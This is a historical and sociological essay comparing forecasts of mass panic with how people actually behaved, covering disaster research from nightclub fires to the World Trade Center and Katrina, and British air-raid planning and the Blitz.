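# Predicted panic and actual behaviour: how societies respond to technological shocks, from the bomber to AI

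## What counts as panic, and what disaster researchers have found

Anyone who plans for a new kind of danger has to estimate what it will destroy and how the public will react. Since the arrival of the long-range bomber, and more recently with pandemics, cyberattacks and artificial intelligence, planners have often expected the reaction to be worse than the destruction. A panic forecast is a prediction that people's behaviour will do more harm than the direct damage, which is whatever the shock destroys or disables before anyone responds.

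In 1938 a committee of eminent psychiatrists from London's teaching hospitals advised the Ministry of Health that, under air attack, mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss (1950) calculated in *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy, that this ratio implied 3–4 million psychiatric cases in the first six months, given the government's own estimates of dead and wounded. He reported in a later chapter, *Argument of Strain*, that the number of patients attending hospitals and clinics with psychiatric illnesses fell when the mass raids came in 1940. The prediction was wrong partly because the bombing began later and did less damage than the government had assumed, and partly because the psychiatrists misjudged how frightened people behave.

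### Panic, fear and sensible flight

*Panic* (Clarke, 2002), a review of the evidence by the sociologist Lee Clarke, starts with the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of panic as excessive alarm that leads to "extravagant or injudicious efforts to secure safety". A slightly stricter definition is excessive fear that leads people to harm themselves or others in a rush for safety. By this definition, a woman who trembles through an air raid and goes to work the next morning is afraid but not panicking. Nor were the people shown on television running from the falling towers of the World Trade Center, since running was sensible.

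Survivors themselves sometimes say "panic" when they mean terror. In June 1999 an American Airlines jet overran the runway at Little Rock, Arkansas, and caught fire, killing 11 of the 145 people aboard. One passenger told investigators that "panic set in", but by his own account he then found a hole in the fuselage, worked with several other men to widen it, and let a flight attendant and six to eight others out ahead of him. A historian who counted the word "panic" in newspaper reports or witness statements would mistake a great deal of terror, and some heroism, for panic.

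Unrest is different again, because rioters and strikers want something from somebody and are usually heading towards a confrontation. A run on a bank or a petrol station isn't panic in the strict sense either, since each person has good reason to join the queue once others are likely to join it.

### How to judge a case

About 130 people died in a stampede at a football match in Ghana in 2001. Clarke points out that police had fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 and that spectators faced locked exits. Attributing those deaths to panic blames the victims for what the police and the stadium's managers did. Any fair account of a shock must therefore distinguish between the direct damage, how the public behaved and how officials behaved.

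A shock can have four outcomes, alone or together: panic, breakdown, political rupture and slow harm. Breakdown is a loss of public order, or the failure of essential services because people stop cooperating or working. A power station that stands idle because its staff have fled is an example, but one destroyed by a missile counts as direct damage. Political rupture occurs when a shock leads to the overthrow or lasting change of a political order by vote, revolt or surrender, and a calm electorate can bring it about. Slow harm is damage to health, income, schooling or trust that builds over months or years without panic or breakdown.

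Eyewitnesses can report a panic the same evening, but slow harm may appear only in death rates or earnings years later. Sociologists who interview survivors about the hours around a disaster can therefore detect panic but are likely to miss slow harm. If they find little panic, that does not show there was little slow harm.

### What people did in fires, and in the World Trade Center

Disaster research began during the Cold War, when the US government asked sociologists to find out how Americans would react to nuclear bombs, according to Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths*. The Disaster Research Center has continued this work since 1963, first at Ohio State University and from 1985 at the University of Delaware, according to the encyclopedia article *Disaster Research*. Its co-founder, E. L. Quarantelli, told Clarke in a letter that in nearly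 700 field studies he would be "hard pressed" to cite more than a few marginal instances of panic. This was an expert's recollection, not a tabulated count, and Clarke concedes that without a full survey of disasters nobody has statistical proof that panic is rare.

Detailed reconstructions of single events are better evidence. The sociologist Norris Johnson and his colleague Feinberg studied the escape from the Cabaret Room during the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky. About 1,200 people were in the room, and 164 of them died. Patrons lined up calmly at the two side exits. When smoke and flames entered the room, some screamed, pushed and jumped over tables, but few turned on each other. Clarke thinks more would have lived if they had felt the urgency sooner. Johnson and Feinberg also found that members of larger groups were more likely to die, with a correlation of 0.79.

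Aguirre, a Delaware sociologist, and his colleagues found the same pattern in the 2003 Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island, where toxic smoke filled the building in under a minute and 100 of 465 people died. *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025), a review of the literature, reports a correlation of 0.86 between group size and the chance of dying. Patrons who had come alone took some of the shortest routes out and had the lowest death rates. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation, and the larger groups also travelled further inside the building before they tried to leave. The most likely explanation is that people spent their last usable seconds looking for friends and spouses, which is hard to reconcile with a crowd in which everyone fends for himself. The state's chief medical officer also found no sign on the bodies of the blows that a fight for the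 doors would have left, so the evidence does not rest on survivors' memories alone.

The World Trade Center attacks of 11 September 2001 produced the largest body of testimony. For the official investigation, Averill, Mileti and colleagues' *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communication* drew on more than 1,000 new interviews with survivors, over 700 published ones and the emergency calls. Investigators at NIST, the US standards agency, had coded 745 written accounts by 435 survivors to prepare the interview questions.

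Almost everyone below the floors the aircraft struck got out alive, which Clarke attributes largely to the evacuees' orderly behaviour. Aguirre summarises a separate analysis of first-person newspaper accounts, which describes people moving down the stairs in single file, not cutting in, and passing information and supplies along the line. Outside, ferries, tugs and other boats carried hundreds of thousands of people across the harbour in an improvised evacuation. The Coast Guard relaxed its passenger limits, and there was no competitive rush for places.

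If anything, people were slow to leave the World Trade Center. In a survey of evacuees described in Occupational Health & Safety's *Study* (2011), about half left the area at once, and many stopped on the way out to seek information or find colleagues. But the case is a weaker test of panic than it looks, because the stairs below the impact floors stayed open and few people on them expected the towers to fall.

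### When panic does happen

According to Auf der Heide (2004), in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, panic usually requires several conditions at once. People see an immediate threat of being trapped in a confined space, the escape routes appear to be closing fast, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, notes that people who believe they are completely trapped, as in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine, do not panic, because they see no way to escape. When panic flight does occur, it generally involves a few people and ends quickly.

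The researcher D. D. Smith was in the room when a bomb exploded in the Tower of London on 17 July 1974, and he interviewed the survivors afterwards. Aguirre reports that, by Smith's count, 20 of the 80 people there acted in panic and another 20 in confusion. But some families and groups of friends held back members who were dashing out.

Smith's figure, a quarter of the people in a room, is too large to call marginal. Both his figure and Quarantelli's can be true, because Smith's describes the moments after an explosion in an enclosed space and Quarantelli's describes whole disasters, most of which never put people in that position. Panic is rare in disasters mainly because the conditions that produce it are rare.

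### Does the answer depend on the definition?

How often people panic depends partly on what counts as panic. Quarantelli describes two usages. In the older one, which comes from everyday speech, panic is extreme and groundless fear, whatever people then do. In the other, it is flight in which people abandon even the strongest social norms, as when parents leave small children behind to save themselves. His own early model, from 1954, used the second definition, which almost no behaviour meets.

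Researchers then went further and argued that flight usually makes sense from the point of view of the person fleeing. Taken to its end, that argument rules out panic altogether, because people pushing at a closing door always have their reasons. This is the fairest complaint against the "panic myth" literature. A definition of panic based on harm done in the rush is therefore more useful than one based on irrationality, although somebody still has to decide when fear was excessive.

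Scholars disagree about whether to keep the concept of panic. Quarantelli told Clarke that social science should drop it. Aguirre, writing against Clarke, would keep it and compare its uses. He lists five: the panic attack of psychiatry, mass hysteria, collective flight, moral panic (alarm at a supposedly dangerous group of people) and a diffuse anxiety in whole societies. He also thinks that the evacuation studies contradict Quarantelli's early picture of the self-centred fugitive. Quarantelli, who developed the classic model of panic flight, and Aguirre nevertheless agree that most people in danger look after those next to them.

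The testimony is also biased. Survivors of the Station fire said that they had not panicked but that others around them had, and interviewers cannot question those who died. Video provides a partial check. In a preliminary study of hundreds of videos of the 2017 Mexico City earthquake, Aguirre and a colleague saw three or four people overcome by screaming or crying, among the hundreds filmed, and no violence.

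Mass panic is uncommon in sudden, local disasters, according to every kind of evidence available. It is much less certain how far this applies to shocks that last for months or leave people no obvious place to run.

### Elite panic and Hurricane Katrina

Officials have fears like other members of the public, but more power to act on them. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives kept the seriousness of the accident from residents, and even from government officials, to "ease the level of panic and concern". Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, distinguish elites who fear panic, elites who cause it and elites who panic themselves, and they call their own argument "evocative, not definitive". The term "elite panic", which came out of their work, now mostly means officials' and leaders' fear of public disorder, which leads them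 to take harmful measures. Disaster sociologists who object to loose talk of panic among crowds have been rather loose in applying the word to officials, though the behaviour they describe is real.

Its standard example is New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, the levees failed, and the flood stranded tens of thousands of people, many in the Superdome stadium and the convention centre. Stories of mass murder and the rape of children in the two buildings were reported worldwide. Mayor Ray Nagin and the police superintendent, Eddie Compass, repeated them on The Oprah Winfrey Show. Nagin had already ordered 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and go after looters. Governor Kathleen Blanco had announced that the arriving National Guard troops knew how to shoot and kill, and that she expected they would. On 4 September, police officers answering a report of gunfire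 shot six unarmed people at the Danziger Bridge, killing two.

Later that month the city's newspaper, the *Times-Picayune*, checked the stories. Six people had died in the Superdome: four of natural causes, one of an overdose and one in an apparent suicide. Workers had recovered four bodies at the convention centre, and only one appeared to be that of a homicide victim.

People did loot, sometimes for food and water and sometimes plainly for other things. But whether someone was called a looter depended partly on race. Scientific American describes two nearly identical news photographs of people wading through the flood with food. One caption used "finding" for two white people, and the other used "looting" for a Black person.

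Under the scheme above, most of the suffering in New Orleans was direct damage, and officials added to it by moving rescuers to guard property. There was also something close to breakdown inside the police force, which later dismissed about fifty of its staff for leaving their posts. New Orleans saw both the "obsession with looting and property crime" and the "actions taken on the basis of rumor" that the disaster sociologist Kathleen Tierney, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Elite panic*, includes in elite panic.

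### What police and emergency planners believe

Whether such beliefs are common among the people who would manage the next disaster is something a survey can test. Drury, Novelli and Stott (2013), in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, questioned 448 people in Britain: 115 police officers, 46 civilian safety professionals (emergency planners, event safety managers, coastguards and fire officers), 120 football stewards, 78 students and 89 other members of the public. Respondents rated statements from 1, strong disagreement, to 7, strong agreement, so that 4 is neutral. The average scores on some of the main items were these:

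| In an emergency... | Police | Safety professionals | Stewards | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crowds fall into mass panic | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| fear and rumour spread by contagion | 5.30 | 5.32 | 5.64 | 5.85 | 5.78 |
| people act selfishly | 3.51 | 3.66 | 4.01 | 4.39 | 3.48 |
| the authorities are immune to panic | 4.65 | 4.49 | 5.11 | 5.25 | 4.56 |
| social order breaks down | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.79 | 4.95 | 4.45 |
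| survivors wait helplessly for rescue | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| survivors help one another | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.67 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| officials should restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |

Police and safety professionals were more sceptical than everyone else about mass panic, yet they accepted most of the ideas behind it, including that panic is contagious and that professionals like themselves are immune to it. They also agreed that survivors cooperate. Police officers believed both that crowds exaggerate danger and that people underestimate it. Drury and colleagues do not find this surprising, because common sense is full of contradictory maxims and people use whichever one fits.

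Across the whole sample, belief in civil disorder accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in support for coercive crowd control, and belief in mass panic for 19 per cent of the variation in support for withholding information. The link to coercion is probably weaker than it looks, because at least one of the coercion items mentioned the tendency of crowds to panic. The police and professional samples were recruited partly through sympathetic colleagues and training organisations, and a questionnaire cannot predict what an officer will order in an emergency. Among the 183 respondents who described their own history, the views of those who had been through three or more mass emergencies did not differ detectably from the views of those who had been through none.

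## Forecasts of civilian collapse under bombing, 1918 to 1939

British officials of the 1920s and 1930s believed much the same things about crowds as the police officers and emergency planners in that survey. They also had to put numbers on those beliefs to decide how many hospital beds to order and how many soldiers to keep at railway stations. They estimated how many people the bombs would kill and injure, and then how badly the rest of the population would behave.

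### The knock-out blow

Sir Hugh Trenchard, chief of the Air Staff from 1919 to 1930, held that the "moral" effect of bombing outweighed its material effect by 20 to 1. By "moral" he meant the effect on morale, or civilians' willingness to keep working and support the war. He had no data for the ratio. *War on fear* (Burney, 2012) cites a historian who called Trenchard "master of the wholly unfounded statistic". The figure nevertheless came up continually in high-level discussions of air power in the 1930s.

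Mackay (2002), in *Half the Battle*, a study of British civilian morale, describes a 1930 story by the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet in which Germany defeats France and Belgium because it has perfected the knock-out blow from the air. Douhet thought that aircraft carrying poison gas could strike a country's political and commercial centres until its people lost the will to go on. *The Blitz Companion*, a history of air raids, counts the military writer Basil Liddell Hart among the leading British advocates of strategic bombing. In 1925 he imagined several great British cities being hit at once and slum dwellers breaking loose to loot. The American air officer William Sherman focused more on industry, arguing in 1926 that factories depended so much on one another that bombers could halt production by destroying a few of them.

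British committees took up both ideas, that the public and the infrastructure were fragile. In 1924 one committee forecast breakdown in the strict sense. It thought the most likely cause of chaos was the "moral collapse" of the people who ran the vital public services. In 1931 a committee on evacuation plotted the fall of 100 tons of bombs on London in a single day. It concluded that they might put every main-line railway terminus out of action, close the Underground and destroy or damage half the important power stations.

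Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, brought the idea to the general public on 10 November 1932, when he told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". One reason he gave was that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of any large town would have to search sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles. The only defence, he said, was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy did. He was speaking in a debate about disarmament, but the same idea also supported the case for rearmament. From 1935, according to Mackay, the government based its defence strategy on a deterrent bomber force, in the belief that only a threat to German morale would protect British morale.

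Winston Churchill told the Commons in November 1934 that continuous bombing would drive three or four million people out of London into open country. Mackay calls this a prediction of panic flight, but the passage reprinted in *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of Titmuss's history, describes people without shelter, food or sanitation, and a small army fully occupied with them. The forecasters seldom distinguished between people who would flee in panic and people who would flee because they had judged it sensible to leave.

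### Fifty casualties per ton

The official casualty estimates all started from the German raids of the First World War, when about 300 tons of bombs fell on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, including 1,413 deaths, or 16 casualties per ton. The rate in London was much higher, at 121 per ton for the two daylight raids of 1917–18 and 52 for the sixteen night raids. In 1924 the Air Staff rounded the night figure to fifty, applied it to any densely populated area, and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

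A footnote in *The Expected Consequences* disputes the Air Staff's ratio of casualties to tons of bombs. The Air Staff had divided 1,088 casualties by 21 tons, whereas the official history of the air war put the tonnage at about 24.5. The casualties included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt or killed in a rush to a shelter in the East End. Fourteen people died in that rush, which is the closest thing to a deadly panic in these figures. Without those 158 people, and with the larger tonnage, the ratio falls to about 38 casualties per ton. Even that depends heavily on a few incidents, including a single hit on a printing works that killed 38 people and injured 85. No fixed ratio could hold for long anyway, because people leave a city under heavy attack and later bombs hit fewer people.

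The casualty forecasts also depended on the weight of bombs an enemy might drop. In the worst raid of the First World War, the Germans dropped three tons on London. The table gives later estimates of the weight, with the casualties each implies at fifty per ton.

| Year of estimate | Expected attack | Casualties implied per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day | 3,750 |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day | 5,000, then 3,750, then 2,500 |
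| 1934 | 150 tons a day | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day | 32,200 |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for a fortnight | 35,000 |

The Air Staff estimated the tonnages with some care. For 1937 it started with 1,710 German bombers that could together carry 2,250 tons a day, subtracted a third for attacks on France, and made further deductions for bad weather, forced landings and British defences. It also allowed for an opening attack of up to 3,500 tons in the first twenty-four hours, which would mean 175,000 casualties at fifty per ton.

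Also in 1937, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated war planning, considered what it would cost to compensate civilians for death and injury. It assumed a 60-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At fifty casualties per ton, that implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, which is close to the Air Staff's figure for that year. The split between dead and injured is the old one-third to two-thirds. The casualty estimate was therefore a projected tonnage multiplied by a ratio from sixteen night raids twenty years earlier.

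By the late 1930s, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the Air Staff's estimate of fifty casualties per ton of bombs had come from. The Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute it, and calculated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office found that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass burials in lime instead.

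Another committee estimated property damage in the same way. Air raids had caused £14,250 of damage per ton of bombs over the whole of the First World War, and £35,000 per ton in the twelve months to May 1918. The committee used the second figure to forecast £550 million of damage in the first three weeks, about five per cent of all the insurable property in the country.

In March 1938 aircraft dropped 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona and caused a reported 3,000 casualties, including 1,000 deaths. The Air Raid Precautions Department, the part of the Home Office responsible for civil defence, adopted the new figure of about 72 casualties per ton. It had no information on how badly the survivors had been hurt, so it assumed that half had serious injuries and half had slight ones. Each ton would therefore kill 24 people, seriously injure 24 and slightly injure 24. The department used this formula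 to work out how many first-aid posts and rescue parties the country needed.

About six months later the Home Office received figures for almost the whole of the war in Barcelona, where 730 tons of bombs had caused 17.2 casualties per ton. This was about a quarter of the rate for the March raids and close to Britain's 16 per ton in 1914–18. At that rate, the 36,000 tons assumed in the 1937 estimate would have caused about 620,000 casualties, a third of the number forecast. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the officials who needed the new figure ever saw it.

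### Three mental casualties for each physical one

On 11 October 1938, less than two weeks after the Munich agreement, eighteen psychiatrists sent the Ministry of Health a report predicting three mental casualties for every physical one. They asked for a service on that scale, with treatment centres in the bombed areas, clinics open day and night on the edges of cities, and camps and work settlements further out. Others gave similar warnings, including the director of one institute, who said that London's trained psychiatrists could deal with no more than "a few teaspoonfuls" of the expected casualties.

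Applying the psychiatrists' three-to-one ratio to the government's 1937 forecast of 1.8 million casualties gives 5.4 million psychiatric cases in two months, whereas Titmuss put the number at 3–4 million in six months. He does not show his working, and in a later chapter he gives the ratio as "two or three to one". The estimate is so rough that it is useful only as a sign of what psychiatrists feared.

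The fear of civilian collapse was based mainly on the experience of soldiers. Croft (2016), in a doctoral thesis on civilian neurosis in the Second World War, describes how psychiatrists drew on the shell-shock of 1914–18 to imagine the coming "war of nerves". Some attributed shell-shock to physical damage or inherited weakness, and others to unconscious conflict. Few had any experience of bombed civilians. According to *Argument of Strain*, some of the observations they relied on concerned only men whom doctors had already judged abnormal.

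Forecasters reasoned from soldiers to civilians, who seemed worse off in every respect. Soldiers had uniforms, units and strict discipline to keep them from thinking about their own safety, while civilians would have to risk death alone and untrained to do ordinary jobs such as bookkeeping. This argument drew on an older theory of crowds, which *Air raids and the crowd* (Jones, 2016) traces to the French writer Gustave Le Bon and the surgeon Wilfred Trotter. In his book, Trotter predicted that civilians in prolonged danger, lacking an army's bonds, would turn into an undisciplined mob. But planners could also have found support in it for forecasting that civilians would hold together. Trotter thought a government could achieve this by giving them jobs to do and reducing class inequality, and Titmuss cites the book for its praise of England's capacity for common purpose.

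The second support was the theory that people under overwhelming strain regress to an earlier stage of development. On this view, bombed adults would demand food, warmth and safety as an infant demands them from its mother. The psychiatrist Hugh Crichton-Miller warned that the civilian would seek "not security, but infantile security". In a BBC broadcast, the psychoanalyst Edward Glover feared that people's first impulse in the face of danger would be "to behave like little children". The theory could make almost any precaution look like an illness. A family that took its bedding down to an Underground station might be showing a symptom or simply avoiding bombs, and the theory offered no way to tell which.

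Not all the analysts were as gloomy as the forecast of three mental casualties for each physical one. John Rickman, who had been a doctor in the previous war, thought that air raids aroused horror out of proportion to anyone's actual risk, and wanted the government to teach people to think in terms of probabilities. According to *When war came home* (Linden, 2021), he believed that most people would quickly regain control of themselves, and that only those with unresolved conflicts from infancy were in real danger of breaking down.

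### Troops, burial forms and deep shelters

From December 1937 until the Munich crisis, the Commissioner of Police, the Home Office and the War Office discussed the Commissioner's request for some 17,000 regular troops to work alongside 20,000 reserve constables, controlling the exodus from London and preventing panic at stations and Underground entrances. Army instructions issued in April 1939 gave the example of soldiers sent to form queues when a hungry crowd in the suburbs rushed the soup kitchens. In 1931 an evacuation committee had gone further and suggested a police cordon round London to prevent "a disorderly general flight". When the Ministry of Health set up a committee on relief for refugees from the bombing, it asked the India Office for someone with experience in the "management" of large masses of people, and was given a retired Inspector-General of Police.

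The army did not want the job of policing a panicked public because it expected to be fighting the enemy. There would also never be enough soldiers or policemen to control a city of nine million. Ministers therefore relied more on the civil defence services, whose primary job, the Home Secretary told the Commons in 1937, was to secure the country against panic. The government also kept most of its plans secret until after Munich, partly for fear of alarming the public and partly for diplomatic reasons, since publishing them would have meant naming the enemy.

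Some preparations were only for deaths. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms to local authorities, which is consistent with the casualty estimates but is not evidence about public behaviour.

Engineers could have built shelters deep enough to stop most bombs, though not all. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, a Communist and a critic of official policy, acknowledged this limit in *ARP* (1938), where he proposed to call a shelter bomb-proof if it could withstand a one-ton bomb, even though a few aircraft could carry four tons. In February 1939 the government rejected deep shelters, partly because officials expected a "deep shelter mentality", in which people who had been safe underground would come up, see the destruction, and become too frightened to go back to work. Jones (2020), in *The psychology of protecting the UK public against external threat*, adds that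 officials also believed this fear was contagious.

Ministers also rejected a national network of the safest shelters because it would have been too expensive and because they wanted equal protection for areas at equal risk, so that no class or occupation felt neglected. Belief in panic was only part of the reason, but it made protection easier to refuse because it made such shelters seem a danger to the war effort. When Soviet aircraft bombed Helsinki in November 1939, officials heard that people there sat in shelters between raids to recover. They took this as confirmation of a policy they had adopted nine months earlier, although resting in a shelter after a raid is poor evidence that people will refuse to leave it.

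### Evidence from London, Barcelona and Shanghai

Some of the government's best evidence about bombed civilians came from London. During the raids of 1917–18 more than 100,000 people sheltered in the Underground night after night, and on one occasion in February 1918 as many as 300,000 did. The 1924 committee considered this, along with reports of disrupted work from the railways and some industries, and concluded that in a future war the moral effect would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical one. The committee was right that a few slow aircraft had kept many people from sleeping at home. But London in 1917 had almost no other organised shelter, so going down to the platforms was a sensible precaution.

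Doctors writing at the time described much calmer behaviour. Linden reports that a 1917 article in *The Lancet* judged extreme psychological reactions to the raids uncommon and expected people to behave more rationally as the raids became familiar. Inquiries at London hospitals found most patients calm, although a man at Guy's Hospital who had lost a leg cried for hours. During the Zeppelin raids, people ran into the street to look, and the authorities had trouble getting them to take cover.

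These reports are not fully reliable, because the government censored news of the raids and wanted the public to appear plucky. Linden also read about 10,000 records from the National Hospital for the Paralysed and Epileptic, covering 1914 to 1924, and found 58 civilians whose symptoms began or worsened because of air raids. Some shook or could not walk, and some were still ill years after the raids had ended. Thirteen of the 58 entered the hospital in 1919, more than in any year of the war. Records from one specialist hospital cannot show how common such illness was, and its doctors had diagnosed a quarter of these patients with physical diseases for which there was no evidence. Even so, the cases look much more like slow harm to a minority than like the mass hysteria that psychiatrists expected on the first night of the next war.

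The Spanish Civil War provided more recent evidence. In May 1939, four months before the Second World War, the Ministry of Health obtained information from Professor Mira, a psychiatrist in Barcelona. He had seen no marked increase in acute mental illness during the civil war and said that hysteria and severe anxiety were very rare. He was more worried about car crashes, which had multiplied because people drove so wildly. His evidence came too late to influence the psychiatrists' report or the shelter decision. Other observers drew the opposite conclusion from Spain. Rickman, for example, relied on impressions from there when he wrote that people could not endure the percussion of the new explosives and ran about aimlessly.

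Planners also had reports from China and Ethiopia of people adapting to air raids without panic. According to Jones, they dismissed these reports on grounds of national difference. Claude Pelly, the British air attaché in Shanghai, thought the Chinese "more fatalistic and possibly less imaginative than the Western races". Such reasoning could be used to dismiss any foreign evidence against a forecast. Officials were less sceptical of foreign evidence when it was alarming. The Air Raid Precautions Department had accepted the casualty ratio from Barcelona without asking whether national differences affected it.

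Prejudice was only part of the reason. Different departments received different reports from Spain, and the Home Office had no regular arrangement for passing them to the Ministry of Health until November 1938. Officials also doubted the loyalty of their own public. They remembered that the home fronts of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary had collapsed in 1917–18, and Mackay lists newer worries, including a mass peace movement and stronger loyalties to class and ideology. The wartime collapses came after years of fighting and without heavy bombing, so they were a reason to worry about a long war but did not support the idea that a population would collapse in the first fortnight.

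A few people dissented. The theorist Stefan Possony argued in 1938 that large cities were too spread out for bombers to destroy. Lord Woolton, who sat on an inquiry into the fire brigades in 1937, later recalled that its members had assumed the public would be "competent and resolute".

### Did prudence require it?

The best defence of the planners is that they had to prepare for the worst. Titmuss read thousands of their papers and found little behind the fear of collapse except "instinctive opinion", but he accepts this defence. The planners could not have known how late and how light the attack would be. He thinks their anxiety about morale might not have looked so mistaken if the attack had come in September 1939 at 700 tons a day. This is fair, because no city had yet endured bombing on that scale, and calm during small raids could not show how people would behave in enormous ones.

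Planning for the worst is prudent only if the plan does little harm when the worst doesn't happen. An unused hospital bed wastes money, and a plan to evacuate children is useful whether or not the adults panic. But refusing to build deep shelters, on the theory that people would not come out of them, leaves people exposed to the bombs the planners expected. Preparing for more casualties can therefore conflict with preparing for a hysterical public, and a planner who takes the most pessimistic view of both may protect people less.

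## Britain under bombing, 1940 to 1941

The German air force began its mass raids on London on 7 September 1940, a year after the war began, and the heavy raids on British cities ended in May 1941. Titmuss compared the forecasts with the outcome in *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of his official history. Two of the history's appendices, *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* and *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, give the figures. The table also draws on his figures for behaviour.

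| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 600,000 in 60 days | about 60,600 in the whole war |
| Injuries | 1,200,000 in 60 days | about 237,000 in the whole war |
| Bombs on London | 700 tons a day for a fortnight, or nearly 10,000 tons | about 9,300 tons from aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Psychiatric cases | 3–4 million in six months | fewer patients at hospitals and clinics |
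| Departures from London | 3–4 million people | a net loss of about 900,000 between mid-1940 and mid-1941 |
| Shelters | people too frightened to come out | at most one Londoner in seven in a communal shelter |
| Work | "moral collapse" of staff in vital services | about six days lost by a worker whose home was beyond repair |

### How much of the error came from where

The 1937 forecast of 1.8 million casualties overestimated both the weight of bombs that would fall and the number of casualties per ton, and London's figures suggest that the two errors were about equally large. In 1940 and 1941 the raids killed 20,083 people in the London region, put 26,019 in hospital and slightly injured 46,992, or about 93,000 casualties in all. The forecast was about nineteen times higher. It covered the whole country, but planners expected London to take the heaviest attack. It implied 36,000 tons of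 bombs, 4.4 times the 8,200 tons that, by British estimates, fell on London in those two years. It also assumed fifty casualties per ton, 4.4 times the roughly eleven that London suffered.

The even split between overestimated tonnage and overestimated casualties per ton depends on how many bombs fell, which nobody knows. Britain had no complete census of bombs until September 1941, so officials estimated the tonnage from the number of German sorties and an assumed load for each aircraft. German records, summarised in *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdom Cities*, an appendix to the official history of Britain's air defence, give 18,800 tons for the major night raids on London. If all of that had landed on the city, the planners would have overestimated the weight of attack by a factor of only two and the casualties per ton by a factor of ten. Titmuss thought that a large tonnage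 probably fell in the sea, in rivers and in remote country, so the true split probably lies between this one and an even one. Even the German figures average only about 265 tons per major raid on London, less than half of what the forecast assumed for every day.

Titmuss estimated the true rate for large cities at 15 to 20 casualties per ton, which is higher than the figure of eleven partly because he counted only high explosive. His estimate is close to the rates for the First World War as a whole and for Barcelona, which the planners had disregarded. The rate depended heavily on population density. In early 1941 a ton of bombs caused about twenty casualties in the most crowded parts of London and fewer than three in the least crowded, so families that moved even a few miles out reduced the toll. Day raids caused about 50 percent more casualties per ton than night raids, but the German switch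 to night bombing explains little of the gap between the forecast and the actual rate, because the Air Staff had based its forecast of fifty casualties per ton on night raids.

The psychiatrists' prediction of three mental casualties for each physical one would have been wrong even with accurate forecasts of physical casualties. Great Britain had about 183,500 physical casualties in 1940 and 1941, which at that ratio would have meant some 550,000 psychiatric cases, but attendance at hospitals and clinics fell. *‘Containment, delay, mitigation’*, an article on waiting and care, reports that admissions to psychiatric hospitals also fell in 1940. The psychiatrist C. P. Blacker studied more than 28,000 cases seen at clinics between 1940 and 1942, and doctors had linked only about 3 per cent of them to air raids.

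Other signs of strain also fell. The suicide rate among women in England and Wales was a fifth lower in 1941 than in the mid-1930s (military recruitment distorts the rate for men). Convictions for drunkenness fell by about a quarter between 1939 and 1941, and those for disorderly behaviour in the street fell too. But these are poor measures of distress. Suicide had fallen during the First World War even in neutral Sweden and Switzerland, and the army had probably taken many of the young men who would have been drinking and brawling at home.

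The forecasters were too optimistic about housing, because a ton of bombs damaged more houses than they had expected. By June 1941 the raids had made about 2.25 million people homeless for at least a day or so, counting some of them more than once. About one Londoner in six had been made homeless. Titmuss looked through some forty books on civil defence published in Britain before the war and found only one essay that gave any attention to homelessness. He wrote in *London's Homeless* that, in the pre-war outlook, blankets were "a luxury" for people whose houses were in ruins.

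### The Tube and the nightly trek

In September 1940 Londoners began using the Tube stations as night shelters without permission, and the government let them stay, as it had in 1917. Officials had long feared that people who went underground would not come up again. Every evening people queued with their bedding to go down to the platforms, and every morning most of them went back to ordinary life. Even at the peak, in September and October 1940, only about one person in seven in the central boroughs slept in a Tube station or public shelter. By November 4 per cent of the population slept in the Tube and 9 per cent in other communal shelters. Another 27 per cent used domestic shelters, including Anderson shelters, the small steel ones that families put up in their gardens. The remaining six in ten slept in their homes.

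Many Londoners took too little care during raids. The Ministry of Home Security surveyed several South London boroughs raided in December 1940 and found that only about half of the people with a shelter within easy reach had used it, although all of them had had time to get there. The ministry estimated that full use of the shelters would have halved deaths and serious injuries among people exposed to 250-kilogram bombs.

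Outside London, people improvised differently, by "trekking" out of bombed towns each evening to sleep in the country and returning in the morning. They travelled on foot, by bicycle, or on any bus, train or army lorry that would stop. *The Attack on the Ports and Provincial Cities*, Titmuss's chapter on these raids, estimates that at least 30,000 people moved in and out of Plymouth every night for about a fortnight in the spring of 1941, and perhaps 50,000 on 24 April. On 10 May between 40,000 and 45,000 trekkers from Merseyside slept elsewhere in Lancashire, in Cheshire or in North Wales. Some householders took trekkers in, while others slept in barns, churches, quarry tunnels and ditches. Some slept in the heather on the moors outside Plymouth, and came out one night when a YMCA canteen stopped and its staff called for customers.

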